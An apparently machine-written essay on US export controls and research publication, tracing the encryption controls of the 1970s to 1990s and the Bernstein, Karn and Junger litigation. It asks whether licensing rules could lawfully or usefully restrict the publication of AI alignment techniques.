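# Export controls on publishing research: the encryption cases, the fundamental research exclusion, and what they mean for alignment techniques

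## When publishing research counts as exporting it

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or foreign persons. American controls cover technical knowledge, which can leave the country in a lecture, an email or a file on a public website. In the 1990s, officials used the controls against people who wanted to publish encryption code. Most published research was outside the controls then, and it still is. Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI model behave as its developer intends or for checking that it does. They again raise the issue of whether a government may require a licence before someone publishes such a technique, and whether that would be wise.

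Whether a licensing rule is legal and whether it works are separate questions. A rule might do some good and still be unconstitutional. It might also survive every court challenge and achieve nothing, because an engineer in Beijing can read a paper from Toronto as easily as one from Boston.

### Control lists and licences

An export control usually starts with a list of the items that worry officials, each described in technical terms and given a code. Someone who wants to send an item abroad looks for it on the list, checks the entry against the destination, and applies for a licence if that combination requires one. The guide that Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, gives its scientists summarises the process as who, what, where and why.

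Two sets of regulations matter most here. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and related technical data. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses, and many ordinary commercial items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the EAR. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the statutes, agencies and lists behind each regime, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* adds that the two regimes treat nationality differently, which universities have to watch.

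| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Items with both civil and military uses | Military items and their technical data |
| Statute | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Arms Export Control Act of 1976 |
| Agency | Commerce Department (BIS) | State Department |
| List | Commerce Control List | United States Munitions List |
| Sharing knowledge with a foreigner in the US counts as an export to | Their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency | Every country where they hold or have held citizenship, or hold permanent residency |

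The Treasury Department runs a third regime, economic sanctions, which works mainly by naming the people and countries that Americans may not deal with.

The ITAR are stricter than the EAR. Berkeley Lab warns that, with very few exceptions, every export of an item on the Munitions List needs a licence, and the State Department's general policy is to refuse licences for countries under a US arms embargo. The EAR cover far more items but require a licence less often. With some exclusions, BIS asserts jurisdiction over every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, and calls these items "subject to the EAR". That status alone does not create a licence requirement. A requirement may come from an entry on the Commerce Control List, or from the buyer or the intended use, so an item that isn't on the list can still need a licence.

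In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added certain AI model weights to the list as part of a wider regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with its architecture they make up a working model. Four months later, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed the entry for weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The text of the repeal, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the rule was never enforced. Controls on AI have fallen mostly on hardware, as Cremean observes.

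### How a conversation becomes an export

"Export" has a much broader legal meaning than its everyday one. Under *Part 734* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which sets the regulations' scope, it includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States. It also includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country, even though nothing has crossed a border.

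Foreign governments often want to know how to build an advanced machine, and a visitor can take that knowledge home without taking any equipment. The EAR therefore defines "technology" as, roughly, the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A release can occur when a foreign person inspects an item closely enough to learn how it works, or through any spoken or written exchange. Site visits, demonstrations and oral briefings can all qualify. BIS acknowledges in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) that readers might not think of some of these acts as exports.

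Deemed-export rules affect universities more than most employers because universities admit foreign students and put them to work in laboratories, even if they never ship equipment abroad. The University of Pittsburgh cautions its staff that a foreign student's part in research on a controlled technology can raise a deemed-export problem, and it lists posting non-public data on the internet as one way to release such technology. A jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, under the Arms Export Control Act for sharing sensitive military information from an Air Force research contract with foreign graduate students. The conviction was the first for a deemed export, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*. Roth's case is very different from that of two scientists writing up results they mean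 to publish, because he was handling restricted data under a military contract. The EAR also have separate exclusions for published material and for fundamental research.

Under the EAR, showing source code (a program as people write and read it) to a foreigner in the United States can be a deemed export, but handing over object code (the translated form that a computer runs) cannot. Encryption software also has its own definition of export. For encryption that BIS controls, putting the program on a website that people abroad can reach is itself an export, so an upload can break the law even if nobody downloads the program. This does not apply if the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer or the code meets the conditions for publicly available software.

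In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to widen the meaning of "export" further, to cover access to an AI model. On 12 June it sent the AI company Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice by which BIS tells one company that a named export now needs a licence, without issuing a public rule. The letter covered two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and applied to all foreign persons anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce had not previously treated access to a model as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is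 transferred.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument. A user who types a prompt gets an answer but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code, so it is hard to say that the company has released any of them. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can use distillation, asking a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But a patient engineer can also reconstruct something like the source code from object code, and BIS does not count the transfer of object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The argument that access is not an export therefore seems strong for a chat window. It does not cover handing over the weights themselves, which the essay treats as probably a release of technology. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June (Cyber Security News, 2026), a week after one of Anthropic's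 customers sued.

### Prior restraint

A licence requirement for a paper, unlike one for a machine tool, delays speech. It therefore raises issues under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which forbids laws abridging the freedom of speech or of the press. A government bar on speech before publication, including a requirement to get a licence first, is called a prior restraint. American courts tolerate prior restraints less readily than almost any other limit on speech.

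Hostility to prior restraint is older than the United States. Until 1695, England licensed its printers and presses, and nobody could lawfully print anything without approval from state or church authorities. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* recounts that press freedom first meant freedom from this system. The Supreme Court first dealt with a prior restraint in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law allowed judges to ban future issues of a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper, and a judge had used it against a paper that tied local officials to gangsters. To avoid contempt, the publisher would have had to clear later issues with the court. Five of the nine justices called this the essence of censorship and struck the law down. Chief Justice Hughes accepted that newspapers abuse their liberty, but held that the proper remedy was punishment after publication.

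Punishment after publication is preferable to licensing, even though the threat of prison can silence a writer as well as any censor, because the government acts after readers have seen the work. Prosecutors must then persuade a court that the Constitution did not protect it. Under a licensing system, no one can read the work until an official approves it, so delay alone is enough to suppress it. The Supreme Court has similarly described the "special vice" of prior restraint as suppressing speech before anyone has properly decided whether the law protects it. Incentives probably make this worse, because an official who clears a harmful paper may have to answer for it, while hardly anyone will notice if a harmless paper never appears.

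The law professors Lessig, Post and Volokh think a duty to get an agency's permission before publishing is almost certainly a prior restraint. They limit the point to rules the government makes for the public at large. As an employer, it can quite likely insist on reading its own staff's work before publication. The doctrine against prior restraint is also not absolute. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War, but at least five justices accepted that some threat to the nation could justify a restraint. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, asked the courts whether the doctrine covers export licences for computer code.

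### Alignment techniques and the censor

A language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict text. This lets it continue almost any document but doesn't give it a consistent way of responding to requests, which alignment techniques provide. In a common method, people or other models rate a model's answers, and further training adjusts its weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers also train models on written principles or worked examples, and some researchers alter a model's internal computations directly. Other techniques test models with sets of probing questions, or try to determine from a model's internal activity whether it is pursuing something other than what its developer wanted.

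Many of these alignment techniques are general steerability methods, which make a model follow whatever aims its trainer chooses, good or bad. This is the source of the worry about publication. A censoring state wants chatbots that keep to its political line. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services, for example, require content to uphold core socialist values. Word filters are a crude way to enforce such a line, because users can rephrase, switch languages or approach the subject indirectly, and the underlying model still has the forbidden facts. A method that changed how the model handled the subject itself, however the user put the question, would be much more useful to the censor, and safety researchers want the same thing for questions about nerve agents.

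It is much less clear how much one publication would add to a censor's powers. China has capable AI laboratories that may find the same method on their own. People outside China also have an interest in Chinese models reliably refusing to help with a chemical attack, so keeping good alignment methods from Chinese developers could itself do harm.

### A paper, its code and its weights

An invented case makes the legal questions easier to handle. A researcher at a US company and a foreign doctoral student at a US university have written a paper on a method that reliably changes how a model treats a whole topic. Their demonstration is benign: the model stops giving help with nerve agents, in any language and under any pretext, and still answers ordinary chemistry questions. Someone who swapped nerve agents for a banned protest movement would have a tool of censorship. The two authors have

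- (a) the paper, which explains the method in prose and equations;
- (b) the training code, as source code;
- (c) the weights of a model they have modified.

A research team may want to put a paper, its code and the model weights on a public website. A reader can learn the method from the paper but must still implement it. The code does much of that work for anyone with a model and enough computing power, and a specialist can also read it to learn the method. A human reader can learn very little from the weights, but they are ready to run. Anyone who thinks the law should treat publication as speech will find the paper easiest to defend and the weights hardest.

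Export law could also matter to these authors before they publish. They have presumably been discussing the method for months. If it were controlled technology, each of those conversations could have been a deemed export to the student's country, and the company researcher would have needed a licence before explaining the idea to the student. A control aimed at papers would therefore also restrict collaboration, unless its drafters took care to prevent that.

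Before a government could sensibly restrict what the two of them publish, the case has to get through five questions:

1. Do export controls already cover the paper, the code or the weights, or do the exclusions for published material and fundamental research keep them out?
2. If they are outside, does the government have an existing legal power that could bring them in, or would Congress have to pass a new law?
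3. Would the resulting rule survive a First Amendment challenge?
4. Could officials describe the dangerous techniques precisely enough to leave the useful ones alone?
5. Would the rule keep the method from a censoring state, given what researchers in other countries remain free to publish, and what would it cost research at home?

The order matters because a failure at one stage can make the later ones irrelevant. For instance, if no statute covers the paper, a court never has to weigh the speech claim. Encryption is the only technology for which the United States has already worked through most of these stages, in cases involving actual code and defendants.

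## How the United States controlled encryption, and how the controls were loosened

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on codes. In the United States, this work fell to the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Older systems required both sides to share a key beforehand, which is manageable for an embassy but impractical for a shop with a million customers. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, officials accepted that the two men had used no classified material but still regarded the technique as classified.

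### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the institute. The IEEE had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference where his group would present more. Meyer argued that the ITAR covered articles on encryption, that the institute was exporting them by publishing them, and that it and its authors might face prosecution. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

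Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that he thought publication was legal. The main danger was the Arms Export Control Act, which a prosecutor could read broadly enough to treat a talk on algorithms as an export of arms. He said Stanford would defend Hellman in court, but Hellman could still go to jail if convicted. He also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills. At the conference that October, the students stood on stage while Hellman spoke for them, and nobody was prosecuted.

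In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the ITAR were unconstitutional insofar as they required private researchers to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. Pierce (1984) notes in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the memorandum was not binding. It stayed unpublished until a House subcommittee released it in 1980, so for almost two years researchers worked under a threat of enforcement that the government's lawyers thought was unlawful.

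Officials used the same regulations against scientists in other fields. Pierce describes how threats of ITAR penalties forced the removal of more than a hundred unclassified papers from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego in August 1982. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the legal theory was the one behind deemed exports, since foreigners might attend an open meeting.

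### The secrecy order on George Davida

The government could also restrict inventions without using export controls. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency advises that disclosure would harm national security. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and a foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on it in October 1977. Six months later, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office forbade him to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The penalty for doing so was a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the office did not justify the order, say how long it would last or tell Davida whether he could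 appeal.

Davida later told Congress that he first heard of the order by telephone, with several students in the room. His department might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it, and he worried about having to prove that he had not leaked it himself.

Newspapers reported the story, and the Patent Office rescinded the order in June 1978. The foundation did not use the formal procedure for getting an order rescinded, which usually meant arguing that too much of the material was already public. Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, attributes the reversal to steps that the university's administrators took outside that procedure. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle management and set up a senior board to review future requests.

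That reform would not have helped the Seattle engineers who received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler at about the same time, because Inman had approved their order himself. His reviewers had disagreed about the device, and he thought such doubt should count in favour of secrecy. The Patent Office lifted the order in October.

Both cases involved people who had applied for patents. Inman said that if Davida had gone to an academic journal instead, the question of an order would not have arisen. The act therefore gave the NSA no power over a researcher who only wanted to publish.

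### Voluntary review

Inman wanted some control over papers too. An internal panel gave him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. He seems to have tried Congress first, with a bill modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even when private citizens produce it. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival".

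The agency also had some influence over research funding, because the National Science Foundation sent it grant proposals on cryptography for comment. But NSA reviewers had approved the grant that Ron Rivest of MIT later used to develop RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems in the world. According to the agency's history, his proposal was so general that they did not spot the threat. In 1980 the NSA offered to take over funding for work by Rivest's colleague Leonard Adleman, who refused because he feared the agency would classify his results. The foundation eventually funded his work, but required him to submit any potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT objected to that wording and negotiated different terms for Rivest.

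At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the agency really needed. In 1981 they recommended a voluntary trial instead:

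- The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
- It would reply promptly with any proposed cuts, changes or delays, and explain them as far as it could.
- An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Authors and publishers could ignore the advice, or decline to take part at all.

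Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

Accounts of the trial conflict. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and found security problems in only two, both of which it resolved with the authors. Two years later, Pierce called the scheme a failure that researchers had almost entirely ignored. Wallerstein's figure seems the better evidence because it is a count, whereas Pierce relied on a 1982 book about the NSA. Forty-six papers is also a lot for a field that then produced fewer than 100 a year. Inman recalled that the review lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

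The NSA was dissatisfied with the voluntary system even while authors were cooperating. It mainly feared a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might get past reviewers and do serious damage. Voluntary review is weakest against such a paper because its author has the most to gain from publishing quickly.

Wallerstein also doubted that other fields could easily copy the arrangement. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and very few of their papers caused concern. The agency that reviewed the papers was expert in cryptography and used it every day. Alignment research has far more authors, many of them abroad, and no government body has comparable expertise in it.

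### Encryption as a munition

The voluntary review covered papers, but programs faced a stricter rule because the Munitions List included cryptographic systems and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". Cash machines and some mass-market products were exempt, but exporting other encryption software required a State Department licence.

Publishing encryption software did not free it from export controls. The ITAR distinguished a "defense article", meaning an item on its control list, from "technical data", meaning the information needed to design, make or use such an item. Technical data was exempt once it was in the public domain, and the regulations counted fundamental research at universities as one way to put it there. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996)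 records that these exemptions did not extend to defense articles, and that neither side seemed to dispute this. Encryption software was itself on the list, so an author who made it freely available to everyone could still be exporting a defense article.

In 1993 the Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, under this rule. Two years earlier he had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Others put it on the internet, and copies soon reached users abroad. A footnote in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit opinion that the court later withdrew, lists Zimmermann among people who had trouble with the ITAR. It also lists the law professor Peter Junger, who said he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules.

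While Zimmermann was still under investigation, MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a book. Books could go abroad freely, and a reader overseas could scan the pages and compile a working program. Volunteers in Europe did this with a later version in 1997. Prosecutors had closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or explaining why, so no court decided whether his program's release was a crime.

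### The move to the Commerce Department

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered non-military encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List, and the Commerce Department's new rules took effect at the end of December. This formally reclassified it from a weapon to a dual-use product, and should have brought encryption software under the EAR's looser rules for published work.

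The new rules denied encryption software several exceptions that applied to other software, according to the Ninth Circuit. Those exceptions covered software that was publicly available, came from fundamental research or teaching, was already offered by foreign suppliers, or contained only a little American content. The rules also introduced a special definition of export that covers uploading encryption code.

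Anyone who needed a licence had to satisfy officials that the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. The officials had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court.

The rules did not restrict printed material, even if it contained encryption source code, but the same code on a floppy disk or CD-ROM needed a licence. On one classification form, the US Department of Commerce put a blank diskette in the residual category for uncontrolled goods and a diskette with encryption programs on it in the controlled category, 5D002. Those programs included the Vigenère cipher, a sixteenth-century method. A Prussian officer had published a way to break it in 1863.

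The government justified the distinction by saying that it was controlling what software does, regardless of any information a reader might also get from it. Code on a disk is ready to use, while code in a book must first be scanned or typed in. Commerce recognised that this was a weak barrier and reserved a right to restrict printed code that machines could easily scan. Without such a restriction, a determined foreigner could get around the rule with some hours of tedious work, while American academics lost their normal way of sharing programs. A similar rule for the invented alignment project would exempt the paper, even with the training code printed as an appendix, but restrict the same code on the project's website.

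### Key length

For commercial products, the argument was mostly about key length. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and every extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. At a billion guesses a second, trying every value takes 2ⁿ ÷ 10⁹ seconds. On average, an attacker finds the right key halfway through.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | When companies could generally export it |
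|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes | From 1992, for mass-market software using approved ciphers |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years | From 1997 if the company promised to develop key recovery; from the end of 1998 without that promise |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years | From January 2000 |

Key recovery meant designing a product so that the authorities could obtain a user's key. Each relaxation also came with conditions, normally a one-time government review of the product and a ban on sales to countries under embargo. Some customers, notably banks, could buy products with longer keys earlier. The figures apply only to brute-force attacks on ciphers in which both sides share one secret key, since a badly designed cipher can be broken much sooner by other methods.

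Software companies cared so much about the controls because 40-bit encryption was far weaker than 128-bit. For several years they shipped web browsers with strong encryption at home, but the versions they shipped abroad used 40-bit encryption, which a well-equipped student could break. Keys at the 56-bit limit could be broken too. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second and found one in less than three days.

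### The rules since 2000

In January 2000 Commerce allowed companies to export encryption products of any key length to most customers after a technical review. Foreign governments remained a partial exception, as did the embargoed countries. Commerce also dropped the review for source code that its author made public without charging a royalty. The author only had to email the government a copy or the web address by the time the code went online. Authors still could not knowingly send the code to an embargoed country, but posting it openly online did not count as doing so.

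The 2000 rule kept public encryption code under the EAR, unlike most other published software, but gave standing permission to export it. Later amendments removed code that met the conditions from the regulations altogether, and in March 2021 BIS dropped the email notification requirement for most of it.

Today, someone who publishes source code for standard encryption doesn't need a licence or have to tell anyone. The email is still required for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. A new cipher already described in a paper may well fall outside that definition, though sending the email is an easy precaution. Compiled programs are also free of controls if the matching source code qualifies. Encryption software kept private remains on the control list.

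### Why the government gave way

The evidence for why the government loosened the controls is mostly timing, and it suggests different causes for different parts of the change. The lawsuits were probably the main reason for the change on published source code. In May 1999 an appeals panel held that the Commerce rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government asked a larger panel to rehear the case, announced a new policy in September, and by January had written an exception for the kind of code that Bernstein wanted to post. The lawsuits explain much less of the change for commercial products. No court had ordered the government to let companies sell 128-bit software abroad, and the loosening began in 1992, before Bernstein sued. The transfer to Commerce was hardly a concession to judges either, since Clinton signed the order before the district court ruled against the ITAR,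 and the new rules kept the licence requirement.

Industry pressure seems to explain the commercial changes better. The 40-bit allowance came out of talks between the government and a software trade association. By 1999, more than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill that would have freed most encryption exports, so the White House risked losing control of the policy if it did not act first.

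American companies argued that foreign rivals were already selling encryption products that they themselves were not allowed to export. They had an interest in exaggerating this, but officials did respond to foreign competition at least once. When the European Union eased its encryption controls in 2000, the United States matched the change within months.

The effect of growing internet commerce is harder to separate from that of industry lobbying, because the same companies made both arguments. The order in which the government loosened controls is some evidence that commerce mattered in its own right. Banks got strong encryption early, and insurers, health providers and online merchants followed in 1998. Views of national security were also changing. Wallerstein had warned in 1982 that too much secrecy about codes could leave American businesses open to sabotage, and Inman eventually worried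 about protecting private computers as much as Hellman had in the 1970s.

Researchers who wanted to publish encryption code benefited from a campaign by companies that mainly wanted to sell products. Alignment researchers might not have such allies. AI companies want to use good alignment techniques, but few would lose sales if a rival's technique stayed unpublished.

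## What the courts decided in Bernstein, Karn and Junger

Researchers without commercial allies would have to rely more on the courts. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, the engineer Philip Karn and the law professor Peter Junger each sued over the encryption controls. Each wanted to distribute source code and argued that the First Amendment protected it. The courts ruled differently in their cases, and the government changed the rules during each one. The best-known ruling, Bernstein's 1999 victory on appeal, has no legal force today.

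### What Bernstein wanted to publish

Bernstein devised Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. It used a one-way hash function, which turns any input into an output of fixed length from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Programmers use hash functions to check files for errors and to sign documents, and the ITAR did not control them, although it did control encryption. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, because anyone could build an encryption system around a published hash function, as he had done with Snuffle. In outline, two people who share a secret key can each feed it into the function and use the unpredictable output to scramble and unscramble their messages.

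He described the method in several forms:

- a paper in English, with analysis and equations;
- source code in the programming language C, which filled fewer than four printed pages;
- instructions in English for programming a computer to do the same thing, almost a word-for-word translation of the code.

The Ninth Circuit noted that Bernstein had left the hash function out of Snuffle, so a user had to supply one and compile the result before the code could encrypt anything. Snuffle was a demonstration of an idea and partly a political argument about the ITAR, and summaries that call it a finished encryption product are wrong.

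In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether the ITAR covered his paper and code. Officials replied in August that Snuffle was a defense article, but did not make clear whether they meant the paper too. He asked again in July 1993, listing five items separately, and in October they said all five were defense articles, so the paper needed the same kind of licence as a weapon. He appealed against the first decision, and the appeal was still pending two and a half years later.

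Bernstein sued in February 1995. Four months later the department wrote that its decisions had covered only the code, and in July 1996 an official confirmed that the paper was not subject to the ITAR. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel (1996), in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. United States Department of State et al*, also recorded a compromise under which Bernstein could publish or teach the English instructions but would need a licence to export them with the aim of helping a foreigner operate encryption software.

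Patel called it "disquieting" that officials had apparently treated the paper as a munition for nearly two years and reclassified it only after a lawsuit. When the government's lawyers argued that an ordinary person could understand the definitions, she pointed out that the office that applied them had misclassified the paper.

### Patel's rulings

Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items the president puts on the Munitions List, so Patel first had to decide whether she could hear the case. In April 1996, in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), she accepted that she could not review a classification. But she ruled that she could hear Bernstein's case because he was challenging the constitutionality of the whole scheme, which Congress had not barred courts from reviewing.

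The government then argued that source code was conduct. For conduct such as flag burning, courts ask whether the person meant to convey a message and whether onlookers were likely to understand it. Patel replied that this test applies to acts, and Bernstein had written something in a language. She saw no meaningful difference between a high-level computer language and German or French. She also thought code could be speech even though it does something. A recipe helps its reader do something, and a player piano roll directs the instrument without any musician reading it, yet both are speech.

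In December 1996 Patel struck down the ITAR's entry for encryption as a prior restraint. The government had argued that the entry was lawful because officials did not care what ideas the code expressed. Patel answered that the doctrine guards against the power a licensing system gives officials to discriminate or delay, whatever their motives. She accepted that most of the ITAR might be a general law about military goods, but found that the encryption entry applied specifically to scientific work on one subject. She also found the ITAR's exemption for academic material too vague.

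Bernstein amended his complaint after control of non-military encryption passed to the Commerce Department, and Patel ruled again in August 1997. Her decision focused on the exemption for printed code (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 1997). The government's lawyers conceded at the hearing that, with printed code exempt, the rules would hold back only less skilled foreigners. Patel replied that the people who most threaten national security are also the most willing to do the extra work of using printed code, so the exemption undermined the rules' purpose. She called the procedural protections "woefully inadequate" and held the Commerce rules unconstitutional too.

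She wrote that calling source code speech did not put encryption beyond all regulation, and that both sides had exaggerated. Bernstein's lawyers assumed that the consequences of speech were irrelevant, while the government's lawyers kept referring to "mere speech" as if they could separate speech from its function. She could have blocked the rules nationwide, but she protected only Bernstein and anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Two weeks later she suspended that order while the government appealed.

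### The 1999 appeal

On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the majority opinion.

Bernstein attacked the licensing system as a whole, which lawyers call a facial challenge. Fletcher took the test for such a challenge from a 1988 Supreme Court case about permits for newspaper racks. The test requires that officials have substantial power to discriminate by content or viewpoint, and that the rule be closely enough connected to expression to create a real risk of censorship.

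The Commerce rules easily met the condition about official power, because they gave officials no guidance more specific than national security and foreign policy. In the newspaper case, the Supreme Court had found that a similar standard, the "public interest", did not really limit officials. The government promised that officials would not discriminate, but Fletcher thought the promise was irrelevant, because people censor themselves when an official has unlimited power, even if the official never abuses it.

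The harder issue was whether source code is expression. Fletcher relied on declarations from cryptographers and programmers, including MIT professor Harold Abelson. Abelson wrote a few lines of code for an ancient method of finding square roots. The definition of a square root doesn't include a way to find one. In this method, you guess the root, divide the number by your guess, average the result with your guess to get the next one, and repeat. For the square root of 10, a first guess of 3 gives 3.17 and then 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places. Computer scientists study this kind of "how to" knowledge, and code lets them state it precisely. Reviewers can also compile a colleague's code and try to break the cipher. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, so it deserves the same protection from licensing.

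The government did not seriously dispute that cryptographers use code to express ideas. It argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly, without informing anyone, and that officials were regulating only this function. Fletcher answered that source code cannot control a computer until someone compiles it, and that programmers write it partly for other people to read. More importantly, she rejected the claim that any "direct functionality", however slight, cancels the protection that expression would otherwise have. Computers would soon obey spoken commands, she wrote, and that would not give the government the power to license speech. In a footnote, she recalled that when the Supreme Court considered the case of a man who burned his draft card, it did not begin by asking whether the fire had a practical use, such as keeping him warm.

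The government also argued that the rules were a general law with only incidental effects on speech. Fletcher contrasted them with building permits. An official could misuse a permit to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but would rarely have the chance. Under the encryption rules, officials regularly reviewed scientific writing, and there was evidence that some people in the field were already censoring themselves.

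Some licensing systems for speech are lawful if they have strong enough procedural protections. The standard list comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about state censors who had to approve films before anyone could show them. Fletcher compared the Commerce rules with the three Freedman safeguards:

1. **The restraint lasts only for a short, specified time.** Commerce could get around its 90-day limit by referring an application to the president, and internal appeals had no firm deadline. The rules failed.
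2. **A court can review the decision promptly.** The rules barred this, so they failed again.
3. **The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove the case there.** The Supreme Court's justices had disagreed about whether this applies to every licensing system. Fletcher left it undecided because the rules had already failed the other two.

Court review alone would probably not have saved the rules, because a judge can do little to check a refusal if the official only has to say that the export would be against the national interest.

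### What the panel left open

Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow and wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive. She objected to the combination of a licence requirement that applied directly to scientific expression, unlimited official discretion, and poor safeguards. A licensing law with precise criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge would have avoided most of her objections. The government did not argue that publishing the code would directly and immediately endanger the country, so the panel did not have to decide whether the exception for such danger applied.

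The panel also expressed "no opinion" in footnote 15 on whether object code is close enough to expression, because Snuffle did not involve any and nobody had submitted evidence that cryptographers use it to communicate. It is therefore a mistake to cite the case as either protecting object code or denying it protection. Patel had gone further in 1996, describing object code as operating like a language, although she did not rule on low-level languages. In the invented alignment project, the training code resembles Bernstein's source code, but the 1999 opinion does not settle the status of the weights.

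The court's order covered more than its reasoning did. The government asked the panel to limit the order to source code and leave the rules on object code, hardware and technology in place. Fletcher agreed that these were separate subjects, but the regulations were so interwoven that narrowing the order would have meant rewriting them line by line, which was not a judge's job. She upheld Patel's order in full.

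She added some remarks that did not decide the case. She wrote that government efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as distinct from encryption products, would seem to strike "deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". She also suggested that controls on encryption might affect ordinary people's constitutional rights, including their right to privacy. This second argument would be weaker against restrictions on alignment research, because alignment methods do not protect anyone's messages.

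### Nelson's dissent

Judge Thomas Nelson accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but he objected to striking down the rules for everyone else. He reasoned that most people who obtain encryption code cannot read it and don't want to. They value it because it keeps their messages private. Programmers write source code because writing object code directly would be extremely slow, and a few keystrokes convert source code into object code. In his view, exporting source code was therefore usually a way of supplying parts for an encryption machine.

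A facial challenge is proper only if a law is aimed at expression or at conduct commonly associated with it. The Ninth Circuit had recently applied this principle to a Seattle ordinance against sitting on pavements, holding that protesters could not overturn the whole ordinance just because sitting can be a form of protest. Nelson thought the encryption rules were similar because they covered hardware as well as software and left people free to print articles containing source code. Officials trying to suppress cryptographers' ideas would have been unlikely to exempt the usual way of publishing them. He would have sent the case back for Patel to decide whether the rules violated Bernstein's own rights, and he thought Bernstein might well have a good claim.

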